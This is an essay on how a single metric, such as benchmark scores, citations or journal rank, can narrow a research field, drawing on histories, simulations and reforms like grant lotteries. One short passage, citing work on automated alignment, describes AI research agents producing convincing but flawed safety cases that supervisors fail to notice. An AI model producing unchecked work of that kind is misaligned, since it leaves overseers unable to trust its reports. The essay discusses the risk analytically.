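Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents. Open-ended research would then be scored, with the reviewer's judgment as the metric. Nobody yet knows whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work, because both papers they reviewed were bad and a program that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

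Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced similar failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model or one set of tools.

### Comparing the two experiments

Both main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why the agents succeeded in one and failed in the other. Agents may need a score to guide them, but the standard of success also differed. Chen's agents had to beat an untrained model and some untested ideas, while Kirgis's had to satisfy reviewers at a leading conference. Nobody submitted the methods from Chen's study to such reviewers. Kirgis's questions had taken the original authors months to answer, and no human researchers were tested on them with a six-day limit.

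A better-controlled test would compare the same agents on the same problem with and without a score, and do the same with people. Even then, the results for agents would apply only to the models tested, and developers have already released stronger ones.

Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid their human researchers. If scored research becomes that cheap, funders who count results will get far more of them by funding work on faults that already have benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare fault may have no benchmark, which leaves an agent with no score to improve. Developers who report that AI does a growing share of their research could therefore make the fastest progress on the best-measured problems. Cheap agents might also free people to define the unmeasured problems, which is roughly the division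 of labour that Chen and colleagues propose.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about also handing agents the unmeasured problems. If agents fail to find a way to make a model safe, people will know. But where the work is hard to check, agents could produce a convincing safety case with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Kirgis's reviewers did notice the errors, but they had spent months on the same question.

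### AI tools in the natural sciences

Researchers in other sciences also use AI, mostly to analyse data. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI. Some of these used older techniques such as support vector machines, so the study is only partly about recent AI.

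Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.33 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a program to map the papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together. They then drew equal batches of papers with and without AI and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less, and the difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

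The productivity figures probably exaggerate the benefit of AI. Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published at least one paper that used AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 1 per cent chance of using AI, someone with 50 papers would have about a 39 per cent chance of being counted, and someone with five papers about 5 per cent. AI users would then look more productive even if AI did nothing for them. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this problem, but they accept that they can't fully establish cause.

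The narrowing is a small difference between two sets of papers, not a measured decline in the range of science over time. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so they can't have reduced the range of the whole by much. Part of the difference may also come from wording, because papers that use neural networks mention them in their abstracts. This could place a paper about rocks closer to one about proteins.

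*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited. This finding and that of Hao and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because a hundred papers may each combine ideas in a new way while all concerning the same few subjects.

Teams that used AI also had fewer junior scientists, 1.99 on average compared with 2.89 in other teams, while the gap in senior scientists was much smaller. Fewer people may therefore be trained in tacit skills, though the study didn't test this. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates another way research might narrow, in which an AI tool gives every team the same advice.

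The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found may come from the availability of data rather than from a metric. They found almost no relationship between scientists' use of AI on a topic and whether that topic was already popular, highly cited or a priority for funders. Data mattered much more. AI needs plenty of it, so scientists used AI where data already existed. Citation counts may reinforce the habit, since AI papers received almost twice as many citations a year as others and employers often reward citations. But a scientist who ignored citations would still need data. If data is the main constraint, paying for new measurements in neglected areas would widen research more than changing how anyone scores papers.

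## Models of how a single metric narrows a field

In nearly every case so far, something else changed along with the metric. Computers got faster, universities grew or money ran short, so it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing the metric caused. In a model, a researcher can vary only the metric, but has to invent the rest of the model.

### Two methods and one score

Suppose a field has two methods. Method A has an error rate of 10 per cent and improves by 0.2 percentage points a year, because people have already tuned it for a long time. Method B has an error rate of 15 per cent and would improve by 2 points a year if anyone worked on it. After *t* years of work on both, the error rates are

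A: 10 − 0.2*t*  B: 15 − 2*t*.

They are equal when 1.8*t* = 5, which is after about 2.8 years.

| Year | A | B, if someone develops it | B, if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 13% | 15% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 11% | 15% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 9% | 15% |
| 5 | 9.0% | 5% | 15% |

If funders and journals reward only the best score, anyone who takes up B will go 2.8 years, most of a doctorate, without a result they reward. So nobody takes it up, and after five years the field has an error rate of 9 per cent when it could have had 5. A really is better every year, so everyone is reading the scores correctly. Bourlard makes the same kind of argument about local optima in speech recognition.

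The example unrealistically assumes that someone knows how fast B would improve. Suppose instead that ten methods have an error rate of 15 per cent and only one of them would improve, but no one knows which. Developing all ten until one overtakes A would take ten research groups 2.8 years each, or 28 group-years. A funder who looked at improvement could drop nine of them after a year, when one method has reached 13 per cent and the rest are still at 15, reducing the total to about 12 group-years. But when improvement is rewarded, a group can report a large gain by starting from a badly tuned version of its method.

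### The cost of coming back to B

Now let skill in B decay. Suppose that for every year in which nobody practises B, the error rate from which a returning group would have to start rises by *d* points, as experienced people retire. After *T* years of neglect B starts at 15 + *dT*, while A has reached 10 − 0.2*T*. The time B then needs to overtake A is

(5 + (0.2 + *d*)*T*) / 1.8 years.

| Years of neglect | Years to overtake A, no decay (*d* = 0) | Years to overtake A, with decay (*d* = 1) |
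|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 16.1 |

If skill in B did not decay, a field that ignored B for twenty years could still recover it in five, but when it decays, each year of neglect adds eight months to the recovery. This assumes that newcomers learn as fast as their predecessors. If they have no one to teach them and improve by only 1 point a year, overtaking A after ten years of neglect takes 21 years instead of 9.4. One small group that kept its skill in B would prevent most of this delay.

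Returning to B can also become easier. Faster computers might let newcomers improve B by 5 points a year, much as graphics processors helped researchers improve neural networks. The value of *d* is also a guess, and it may be close to zero for a method that people can learn from a textbook.

In a 1991 simulation by the organisation theorist James March, members of an organisation lose knowledge while still working there. They learn from a set of official beliefs, which the organisation updates with what its best-informed members know. According to the summary in *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020), when members adopt the official beliefs quickly, the organisation can't benefit from their unusual knowledge because they have already forgotten it.

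### Effort moves to the measured task

A researcher might maintain B out of interest alone. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model in 1991 that explains why a bonus for something else can stop this. In the model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The employee finds extra effort tiring, but will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed salary.

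Suppose a researcher is content to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how they are divided. The employer asks for 20 hours on raising a benchmark score and 20 on work that nobody can measure. If both are essential, the value of the week might be

√(measured hours × unmeasured hours) = √(20 × 20) = 20.

The employer then offers a bonus for the benchmark score. Moving an hour to the benchmark earns the researcher money and takes no extra effort, so the researcher moves all of them. Even if the researcher works 50 hours, the value of the work is √(50 × 0) = 0. Here the best bonus is zero, even if the employer can measure the score perfectly.

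The result holds only when the tasks compete for the same hours. If the unmeasured work also raised the score, as good record-keeping might, a bonus would encourage both kinds of work. Holmström and Milgrom also considered splitting the jobs, so that some people do the measurable work under strong incentives and others do the rest on a fixed salary. The ALPAC committee had recommended a similar division for language research.

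### Selection without anyone responding to incentives

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, did without the calculating employee. The 100 laboratories in their simulation never cheat and never change their methods to get ahead. They differ in how much effort, *e*, they put into avoiding false results, on a scale from 1 to 100. In each round a laboratory starts a study with probability

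1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*,

so careful laboratories do fewer studies. If *W* is the chance of detecting a real effect, the chance of finding one that isn't there is

*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

In this model, one hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result on a new question but no negative ones. With *W* fixed at 0.8, these assumptions give the following figures.

| | Careful laboratory (*e* = 75) | Hasty laboratory (*e* = 15) |
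|---|---|---|
| Studies per 100 rounds | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Share of studies with a positive result | 12.5% | 26% |
| Papers per 100 rounds | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of papers that are wrong | 36% | 69% |

In one model, an old laboratory closes after each round and a new one opens. Ten laboratories are drawn at random, and the new laboratory copies the methods of whichever has the most credit, with small random changes. Credit comes from publications, and careful laboratories publish less, so few new laboratories copy them. Over the generations, effort fell to the lowest value on its scale, and most published findings were false.

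Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, under conditions that strongly favoured it. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained by publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, far more than in any real field, replication only slowed the collapse of effort. With enough replication, careful laboratories could gain more credit on average than hasty ones. But the laboratories with the most credit were hasty ones that nobody had caught, and the top laboratory in each sample founded the next one. The outcome therefore depends on steep competition for jobs. If middling laboratories also trained successors, replication would presumably protect careful work better.

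The model assumes that effort doesn't affect *W*, which favors hasty laboratories because they are as likely as careful ones to detect a real effect. A hasty laboratory publishes slightly more true findings, about 6 per 100 rounds compared with 5, but also many more false ones. In psychology, where haste often means a small sample, hasty researchers would also miss more real effects.

For evidence from real fields, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated complaints. The lack of improvement suggests that advice alone doesn't change methods, but it doesn't match the decline that the simulation produced.

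Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, tested another implication, that if selection favours people who publish more, recent researchers should produce more than earlier ones. The study compared scientists, engineers and health researchers who began publishing in the late 1990s with those who began in the early 2010s. Depending on the field, the later group published 22 to 46 per cent more papers in their first ten years, but the number of authors per paper rose by 39 to 62 per cent. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, individual output changed by between −9 and +8 per cent. The one clear increase, in chemistry and materials science, disappeared under other reasonable ways of calculating it.

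Longer publication lists are poor evidence that researchers are working less carefully, but they don't refute the simulation either. Smaldino and McElreath had noted that researchers can raise their paper counts by joining more teams. Leibel also left out the social sciences, including psychology, and used records that start in 1996, by which time selection for output may already have had much of its effect.

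### Communities that settle too early

Researchers can also give up a good method when no job depends on it. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gave the example of four medical researchers who are comparing a new treatment with a familiar one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on whichever treatment looks better, so only the last two try the new one. It is in fact better, but both happen to get mildly discouraging results, which are 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse. When all four hear both results, each of them updates by Bayes' rule:

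new odds = old odds × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6).

The most hopeful researcher's estimate falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and the others' estimates end up lower still. All four now work on the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover the mistake. If the most hopeful researcher had not heard about the colleague's result, her estimate would have fallen only to 0.56 and she would have tried the new treatment again.

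Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, every researcher saw everyone's results. In others, the researchers were arranged in a ring and each saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better treatment, because a chance run of misleading results reached fewer researchers before someone could correct it.

In a more general model in 2010, Zollman found that researchers who start with strong opinions also protect a group from settling too early. If they are poorly informed as well, they may never agree. Diversity therefore benefits a group only for a while. His historical example was the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach and convinced nearly everyone. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly.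 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later received a Nobel Prize for showing that this bacterium causes most ulcers.

A public leaderboard resembles the fully connected group in Zollman's models, since everyone sees every score at once. The resemblance is limited because the treatments in those models have fixed success rates, and the difficulty is finding out which is higher. In the example of A and B, by contrast, everyone knows that A is better now, and hiding the scores would not tell anyone that B could improve.

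*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that poor communication helps only under rather special conditions. Zollman had given the two treatments success rates of 0.500 and 0.501. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better treatment's success rate was 0.51, and there was no detectable advantage at 0.525 or above. The ring also helped larger communities less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

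So isolation helps only when evidence is scarce or the difference between the options is tiny, which is when researchers most need each other's data. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer that some researchers keep testing the less popular option while everyone shares results. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that measures to preserve diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. In a recent review, Zollman (2025) writes that general questions about how networks shape beliefs have no unequivocal answers, though models and experiments give fairly robust answers once someone specifies the details.

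Partial isolation may be more useful when conditions change. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) models close-knit groups that hear from one another only occasionally. Each group settles on one option, but the groups can settle on different ones, and the community does much better than one with only close ties. The small groups that kept working on neural networks for speech recognition were in roughly this position when graphics processors arrived.

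### Searching without an objective

In 2011, the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and removed the score from the search. Their simulated robots had to learn to get through a maze. Usually, a program scores each robot by how close to the exit it ends up and breeds the next generation from the best. In their hard maze this score was misleading, because some dead ends were close to the exit, while the only route through first led away from it.

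In their alternative, novelty search, the program bred from the robots that ended up somewhere new. If a robot's end point is at distances *d*₁ to *d*ₖ from the *k* most similar end points so far, its novelty is

(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*.

Once earlier robots had filled the nearby dead ends, another robot that ended up there earned little credit for novelty, so the search moved on. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while the usual procedure of breeding from the highest-scoring robots solved it in 3. Breeding from robots chosen at random solved it in 4, so selecting by score did no better than selecting at random.

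The maze suited novelty search because its outer wall limited the number of new places a robot could reach. When Lehman and Stanley opened the wall, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search did hardly better than the usual procedure. The same year, Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez tried a task with many more possible behaviours and found that searching for novelty alone worked no better than following the score. They had more success using novelty to add variety to a search that still followed the score.

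A score is very useful when improving it leads towards the goal. A thief opening a lock with six dials of ten digits each needs at most 60 tries if the lock clicks whenever a dial is right. Without the clicks, a thief who tries a new combination each time needs about 500,000 tries on average. The word error rate gave speech researchers the same kind of feedback as the clicks. Even in the maze, Lehman and Stanley needed the objective to recognise a robot that had reached the exit.

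### AI advice as a source of narrowing

In August 2026 Fazelpour and colleagues simulated copying on a misleading landscape. Each of 100 research teams makes 20 yes-or-no choices about how to work, and the whole combination receives a single score. The value of each choice depends on nine of the others. In each round a team may copy its most successful neighbour. Otherwise it changes one choice within its own expertise or asks an AI tool for advice. The tool can advise on only ten of the choices, and it recommends whatever the best-scoring team in the community is doing.

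Such advice can fail even when the best team is doing well. Suppose a team chooses between two kinds of analysis and two kinds of data.

| | Data P | Data Q |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis X | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Analysis Y | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The leading team uses X with P. A team using Y with Q hears that it should switch to X, but switching while keeping Q would lower its score from 0.7 to 0.3. In the simulation, the team rejects the advice and has wasted a round in which it might have discovered something.

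Uniform advice from the tool reduced the variety of the teams' methods by 25 per cent on average. When the choices the tool could advise on were largely independent of the rest, moderate use improved the community's final score, because teams were agreeing on something good. When those choices depended more on the rest, the tool gave little benefit at best, and heavy use made the final result worse. Teams that could explore 15 of the 20 choices themselves often gained at first but ended up behind similar teams without the tool.

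When the tool recommended a team picked at random from the top tenth, it helped only where the choices were largely independent. Advice fitted to each team's other choices helped much more widely. But Fazelpour and colleagues gave this version of the tool perfect knowledge of every team's methods and of how any change would affect that team's score, which they acknowledge is highly idealised. The teams also always know their own true score, so none can adopt bad advice by mistake.

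### Nielsen's case against one metric for everyone

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in 2010 that the harm comes from everyone using the same few metrics, however good they are. He accepts that any committee choosing whom to fund is in effect using a metric, but he opposes a "centralized metric", one that applies across much of science, such as total citations.

He gives three reasons. A shared metric selects similar people, it ties everyone to whatever it happens to reward, and any error in it spreads through the whole system, as errors by credit-rating agencies did before the financial crisis of 2008. To illustrate the second reason, he imagines a funder that rewards scientists for YouTube views. If a better video service appears, scientists won't switch to it until the funder changes its rule, and the funder has no reason to change the rule until scientists switch. Machine translation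 researchers were stuck with BLEU in much the same way.

The first reason rests on work by Scott Page and colleagues, who showed that under certain conditions a random group solves a problem better than a group of the highest scorers. Suppose a funder can support 50 of 1,000 applicants, and the problem needs an unusual skill that 30 of them have, none of whom score in the top 50. The top 50 will lack the skill. Fifty people chosen at random have about a 79 per cent chance of including someone who has it, although they will be weaker in other ways. Nielsen also mentions mixing the two methods. Forty top scorers and ten people chosen at random would have about a 27 per cent chance.

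This argument depends on whether such a hidden skill exists, which nobody can know beforehand. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Page's theorem is close to trivial once one writes out its assumptions. Nielsen's conclusion doesn't need the theorem, since using many metrics is sensible whenever a single metric might be wrong. But many metrics also make methods harder to compare, as happened with models of satellite images.

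### From a model to a real field

Rosenstock and colleagues call models like Zollman's "how-potentially" stories, meaning that they describe something that could happen in a real community and deserves investigation. They see no good way to tell which real communities match which model. A small field with noisy data might resemble the ring of researchers more closely than a large field with clear results would, but nobody has measured most fields closely enough to say.

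In each of these models, the modeller also decides which method is better. Real funders don't know that, so no simulation can show whether heterodox economics or rule-based translation was a neglected method B or a worse method. Simulations also can't show how fast skill decays.

*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) examined claims about how drugs affect genes and treated the scientists who had published on each claim as a community. Claims from centralised communities were much less likely to replicate, apparently because their members' experiments were not independent. This supports the general worry about close connection, but it concerns collaboration rather than how the work was scored.

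The example of A and B could be tested more directly. Speech recognition, chess and image recognition have decades of dated scores, so a historian could estimate whether each abandoned method was improving faster or slower than its replacement when researchers left it. If most of the abandoned methods were improving more slowly, the field was right to drop them. However, there are no scores for a method after work on it ended, and none for methods that nobody developed.

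## What the cases share and where they differ

Nobody can run a real field again under a different metric, as a modeller can, but one field can be compared with another.

| Field | Metric | Who set it | What the field dropped or neglected | Worse, or invisible to the metric? | Where it survived | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German forestry | Yearly volume of timber | State officials | Mixed stands; villagers' uses of the forest | Largely invisible | Dissenting foresters kept mixed stands; nobody recorded most of what villagers knew | Mixed stands, slowly; villagers' uses, largely not |
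| Psychology | *p* below 0.05 | Textbook writers and editors | Negative results; studies of single participants | Invisible | Skinner's journals; vision research; neuropsychology | Both in part |
| Computer chess | Tournament results | Programmers, borrowing from chess players | Selective search; models of human thought | Search was worse on 1970s computers; human thought was invisible | Go programming; psychology | Search, yes; human thought, barely |
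| Speech and translation | Word error rate; BLEU | DARPA; IBM researchers | Neural networks for speech; rules from linguistics | Networks were close but underdeveloped; rules were worse at the task | A few speech groups; linguistics departments | Networks, yes; rules, no |
| British economics | Journal rank | Departments competing for state money | Heterodox economics; history of economic thought | Disputed | Business schools; specialist journals | Mostly not, apart from Minsky's account of crises |
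| Machine learning | Benchmark accuracy | Researchers, following DARPA's example | Mathematical guarantees; methods that need little data or that people can read | Worse for images and speech; invisible where data are scarce | Specialists; businesses with tables of data | Decision trees never left; the demand for guarantees has not returned |
| AI developers | Benchmarks, revenue and AI's share of research | Companies, customers and investors | Anthropic's implied duty to pause; openness about methods | Mostly invisible; the worth of the pledge is disputed | Developers that still publish | Pauses, by choice; openness, no |
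| AI safety and automated research | Safety benchmark scores | Researchers and developers | No known loss yet; undefined problems are at risk | Too early to tell | – | – |

AI developers guide their work by several metrics, none of which decides success alone, and safety researchers have only recently begun to rely on scores. The comparison therefore draws mostly on the six older cases.

### Who chose the metric

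The cases offer little evidence that researchers abandon a metric more easily when they chose it themselves than when someone else imposed it. Psychologists adopted the 0.05 threshold without pressure from a funder and kept it through decades of criticism. Translation researchers went on using BLEU long after colleagues had shown its faults. By contrast, DARPA generally set speech researchers harder tasks once error rates had fallen, and the Saxon finance ministry paid for a study of its own failing spruce.

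This is probably because a funder can change a rule by deciding to, while nobody has that authority over a field. If one author switches to a better metric, nobody can compare the new results with earlier ones. In British economics, the panel could not withdraw the list that departments followed because it had never made the list official.

The source of the metric matters more to the people who lose by it, because it can determine whether they have an alternative. Skinner's students disliked the editors' rule and started a journal, but villagers who disliked the state's forestry couldn't create another forest.

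### How the knowledge went missing

Economics lost knowledge through its appointments and doctoral training. This kind of loss takes a generation, and people can see it coming. A few appointments can reverse it while somebody still practises the method being lost.

Other knowledge was lost because nobody wrote it down. Officials recorded timber but not what villagers knew. Psychologists kept failed experiments to themselves, and speech researchers seldom described designs that had raised the error rate. Counting staff or students would not have revealed these gaps. Some gaps are also much harder to fill than others. Psychologists can repeat a failed experiment, at some expense, but researchers can no longer ask eighteenth-century villagers what they knew.

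### How dropped methods came back

Neural networks returned to speech recognition partly through people who had never stopped working on them. Single-participant research also survived through people who kept doing it. Computer chess researchers instead reinvented selective search. Neither the null-move method nor AlphaZero used the crude formula that the Northwestern programmers had discarded.

The small speech groups sped up the recovery, though nobody knows by how much. Without them, someone would probably have reinvented the method once the processors existed.

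### Three explanations for the narrowing

If a metric caused the narrowing, it should begin when a field adopts the metric and ease when someone changes the rule. Psychology fits this pattern best. Registered reports contain far more negative findings than ordinary articles, although both can use the same significance tests. The metric therefore accounts for psychology's missing negative results, but not for the decline of single-participant research, because psychologists were moving towards group averages before they adopted the p-value. British economics fits the pattern less well than its critics suggest, since American departments narrowed without a national assessment.

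Machine learning is the best example of a metric that sped up a change with other causes. The field settled on neural networks only when graphics processors and large datasets gave them an advantage. Because researchers were all watching the same score, they saw the advantage at the same time and had a reason to switch. Even Lotfi and colleagues, strong critics of benchmarks, accept that the structure of the industry, the cost of computing and agreement on methods that work contributed. They claim only that benchmarks plausibly amplified the narrowing.

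A metric might also delay a change. Lotfi and colleagues note that Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco described a neural approach to translation in 1997, well before neural programs overtook statistical ones in the mid-2010s. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the newer method's merits, but think it had to wait until it could outscore statistical programs almost at its first attempt. Some of the delay was unavoidable because the computers and data of 1997 were inadequate. No one knows how much of the rest was due to scoring.

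To show that a field was right to narrow, one needs a standard other than the metric. The move away from rule-based translation is the strongest case in the table by this test, because human judges came to prefer the newer systems, which also scored better on BLEU. Chess programmers can point only to games won, which is conclusive if the aim was to win but irrelevant if it was to understand thought. Even in translation, the evidence supports only the change of method and doesn't show that students were right to stop learning linguistics.

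The three explanations can all be partly true of one field, and in forestry they are hard to separate. The treasury wanted timber before anyone could measure a forest properly. Without Cotta's tables, it would still have favoured timber over acorns and bark, but it could not have planned a whole forest around timber.

### The cases that nobody hears about

Neural networks and selective search are famous examples of neglected methods because they came back. Hardly anyone writes the history of methods that researchers dropped and never missed.

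The known cases can't show how often a metric does harm. Suppose a field abandons 100 methods, of which 10 were worth keeping. Five of those return and become well known, and historians also write about one of the useless ones. In the histories, five of the six abandoned methods, or 83 per cent, were valuable, when the true figure is 10 per cent. If 40 had been worth keeping but only one in eight of them returned, the histories would look the same. The known cases overstate the share of abandoned methods that were valuable, but they also leave out every good method that never returned, so an estimate of harm based on them could be too high or too low.

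Lotfi and colleagues concede that all their examples eventually succeeded. One is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Its authors did not claim to beat existing methods, and a reviewer thought the paper might not yet be strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it. This was at most a near miss. Similar papers that reviewers rejected and nobody revived would be more informative.

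A fairer sample would start from a list made before the outcome was known, such as every entry in an early DARPA contest or every application a funder rejected in one year. Researchers would then have to follow every case on the list, including the dull ones.

### Declarations against journal metrics

The best-known general reform began in December 2012, when journal editors and publishers met at the American Society for Cell Biology's conference and drafted the *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment*. It asks institutions not to use a journal's impact factor as a substitute for judging an article or a scientist. More than 25,000 individuals and organisations have signed it, according to DORA, the organisation that promotes the declaration.

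Signing the declaration commits them to less than it may seem. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, signed in 2020, but *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022) points out that the declaration does not explicitly forbid using journal metrics as one part of a decision. *Science of science* (2022) reports that universities were still using the impact factor for promotion and tenure. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, about 40 per cent of American and Canadian universities mention the impact factor in their promotion policies. That figure appears to come from a 2019 study by Erin McKiernan and colleagues, where it applies only to research-intensive universities.

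The blog also reports that University College London has rewritten its promotion criteria and that Chinese policies have banned impact factors and similar targets from hiring and funding decisions. But journal lists still played a part in the hiring of British economists after many universities had signed. To measure the effect of signing, someone would have to compare appointments at universities that signed with those at similar universities that did not, before and after.

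The European agreement of July 2022 on reforming research assessment requires more of its signatories. Leiden Madtrics' *Launch of a new tool to track CoARA signatories* reports that over 800 organisations have signed, most of which belong to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, signatories must submit an action plan within a year and finish one review of their assessment practices by 2027. ERA Portal Austria's *Study shows growing progress on research assessment reform across Europe* (2026) reports that an independent study for the Commission found many signatories had begun to change how they evaluate people and projects. The study is a baseline that describes procedures, and only a later study could show whether research has become more varied.

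Both reforms put more weight on expert judgement and less on journal metrics. That would help a historian of economic thought whose journals rank low, but it would not have helped someone like Frege, whom the experts dismissed.

### Lotteries for grants

A lottery weakens the effect of any ranking, including one by experts. *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Nature*, says that more than ten funders have tried one. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among proposals near the funding line that its statistical model can't separate. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has put every exploratory proposal that reviewers judge good enough into a draw. The argument for lotteries is that reviewers disagree. In a 2018 study, 43 reviewers scored the same 25 applications and reached almost no consensus.

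*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes an obvious drawback of the New Zealand method. When two proposals are both good enough, the draw may fund the weaker one and reject the other, even if the other is clearly better. The Swiss method reduces this risk but keeps more of the original ranking.

Much of the evidence concerns who applies. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100 in the latest round after the Academy introduced a draw for small grants in 2022. The share of awards to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 per cent, while the share to people outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85 to 87 per cent. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch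 to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, used the Academy's other schemes as a comparison and still found about 500 extra applicants a year. They suggest that a larger pool could broaden the range of ideas, but they measured only the applicants' characteristics.

A German foundation that supports innovation in university teaching holds a lottery before anyone writes a full proposal. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that this cost 68 per cent less than reviewing full proposals from every applicant would have. Women's share of awards rose to about 47 per cent, from 38 per cent in an earlier first-come, first-served round. The rise was only just significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and would have missed the 0.05 threshold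 on the usual two-tailed test.

The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme offers evidence about the research itself. *Evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) 1000 Ideas programme* (2026), which the fund commissioned from the consultancy Technopolis, describes small grants for radically new ideas, with anonymous applications and a draw among the proposals a jury considers fundable. Compared with the fund's ordinary grants, awards depended less on applicants' past citations and more on signs of novelty, such as publications that combine fields rarely found together. Vingre adds in *Funding high-risk research* that citation results varied more than usual and that about a quarter of award holders said their projects had not met their original objectives.

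Vingre attributes the change in what the fund supports to the lottery. This is hard to establish, because concealing applicants' names would by itself weaken the link between funding and past citations. A random draw also doesn't make novel proposals more likely to win. If novel work did better, the cause was more likely the call for risky ideas or the jury's choice of which proposals entered the draw.

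Winners of a similar lottery at the Volkswagen Foundation told Times Higher Education, in *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial*, that it helps niche subjects because juries tend to come from large disciplines. Winners have reason to favor the lottery, but their reasoning is sound. A bigger limitation is that the Austrian grants last two years at most, which is long enough to test an idea but too short to support someone who trains students in a neglected method. A CoARA working group concludes in *Assessment lotteries* (2026) that the effect of lotteries "remains largely unknown".

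One advantage of lotteries over the other reforms is that researchers can compare winners with losers as in a drug trial, because chance decides who gets the money. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues did this in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, following 88 applicants in New Zealand for an average of 3.8 years. If a funder also supported a few randomly chosen proposals that its reviewers had rejected, it could begin to estimate how often those reviewers turn down good work.

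### Parallel criteria

Lotfi and colleagues want conferences to score papers under several rules at once and accept the best under each. Suppose reviewers mark papers out of 10 for novelty and for benchmark results. A paper with 9 for novelty and 3 for benchmark results averages 6 and ranks below one with 7 for both. If the conference ranked the two qualities separately, the first paper could be accepted for its novelty.

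This proposal has no trial results, but parts of it already exist. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* judges papers on correctness and significance without requiring a benchmark gain, and the conference ICML has a separate track for papers that argue a position.

*Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes an experiment that comes closer to a test. For one 2024 call in the humanities and social sciences, the foundation had applicants review one another's proposals while a conventional panel also judged them, and it undertook to fund selections from both. The experiment varied the judges, not the criteria, but a conference could use the same design, record which ranking each paper was accepted under, and check years later which papers other researchers had built on. Authors would probably learn to write for the novelty score, as they did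 for the benchmark. And a paper accepted for its novelty will do little for its author's career if employers look only at benchmark results.
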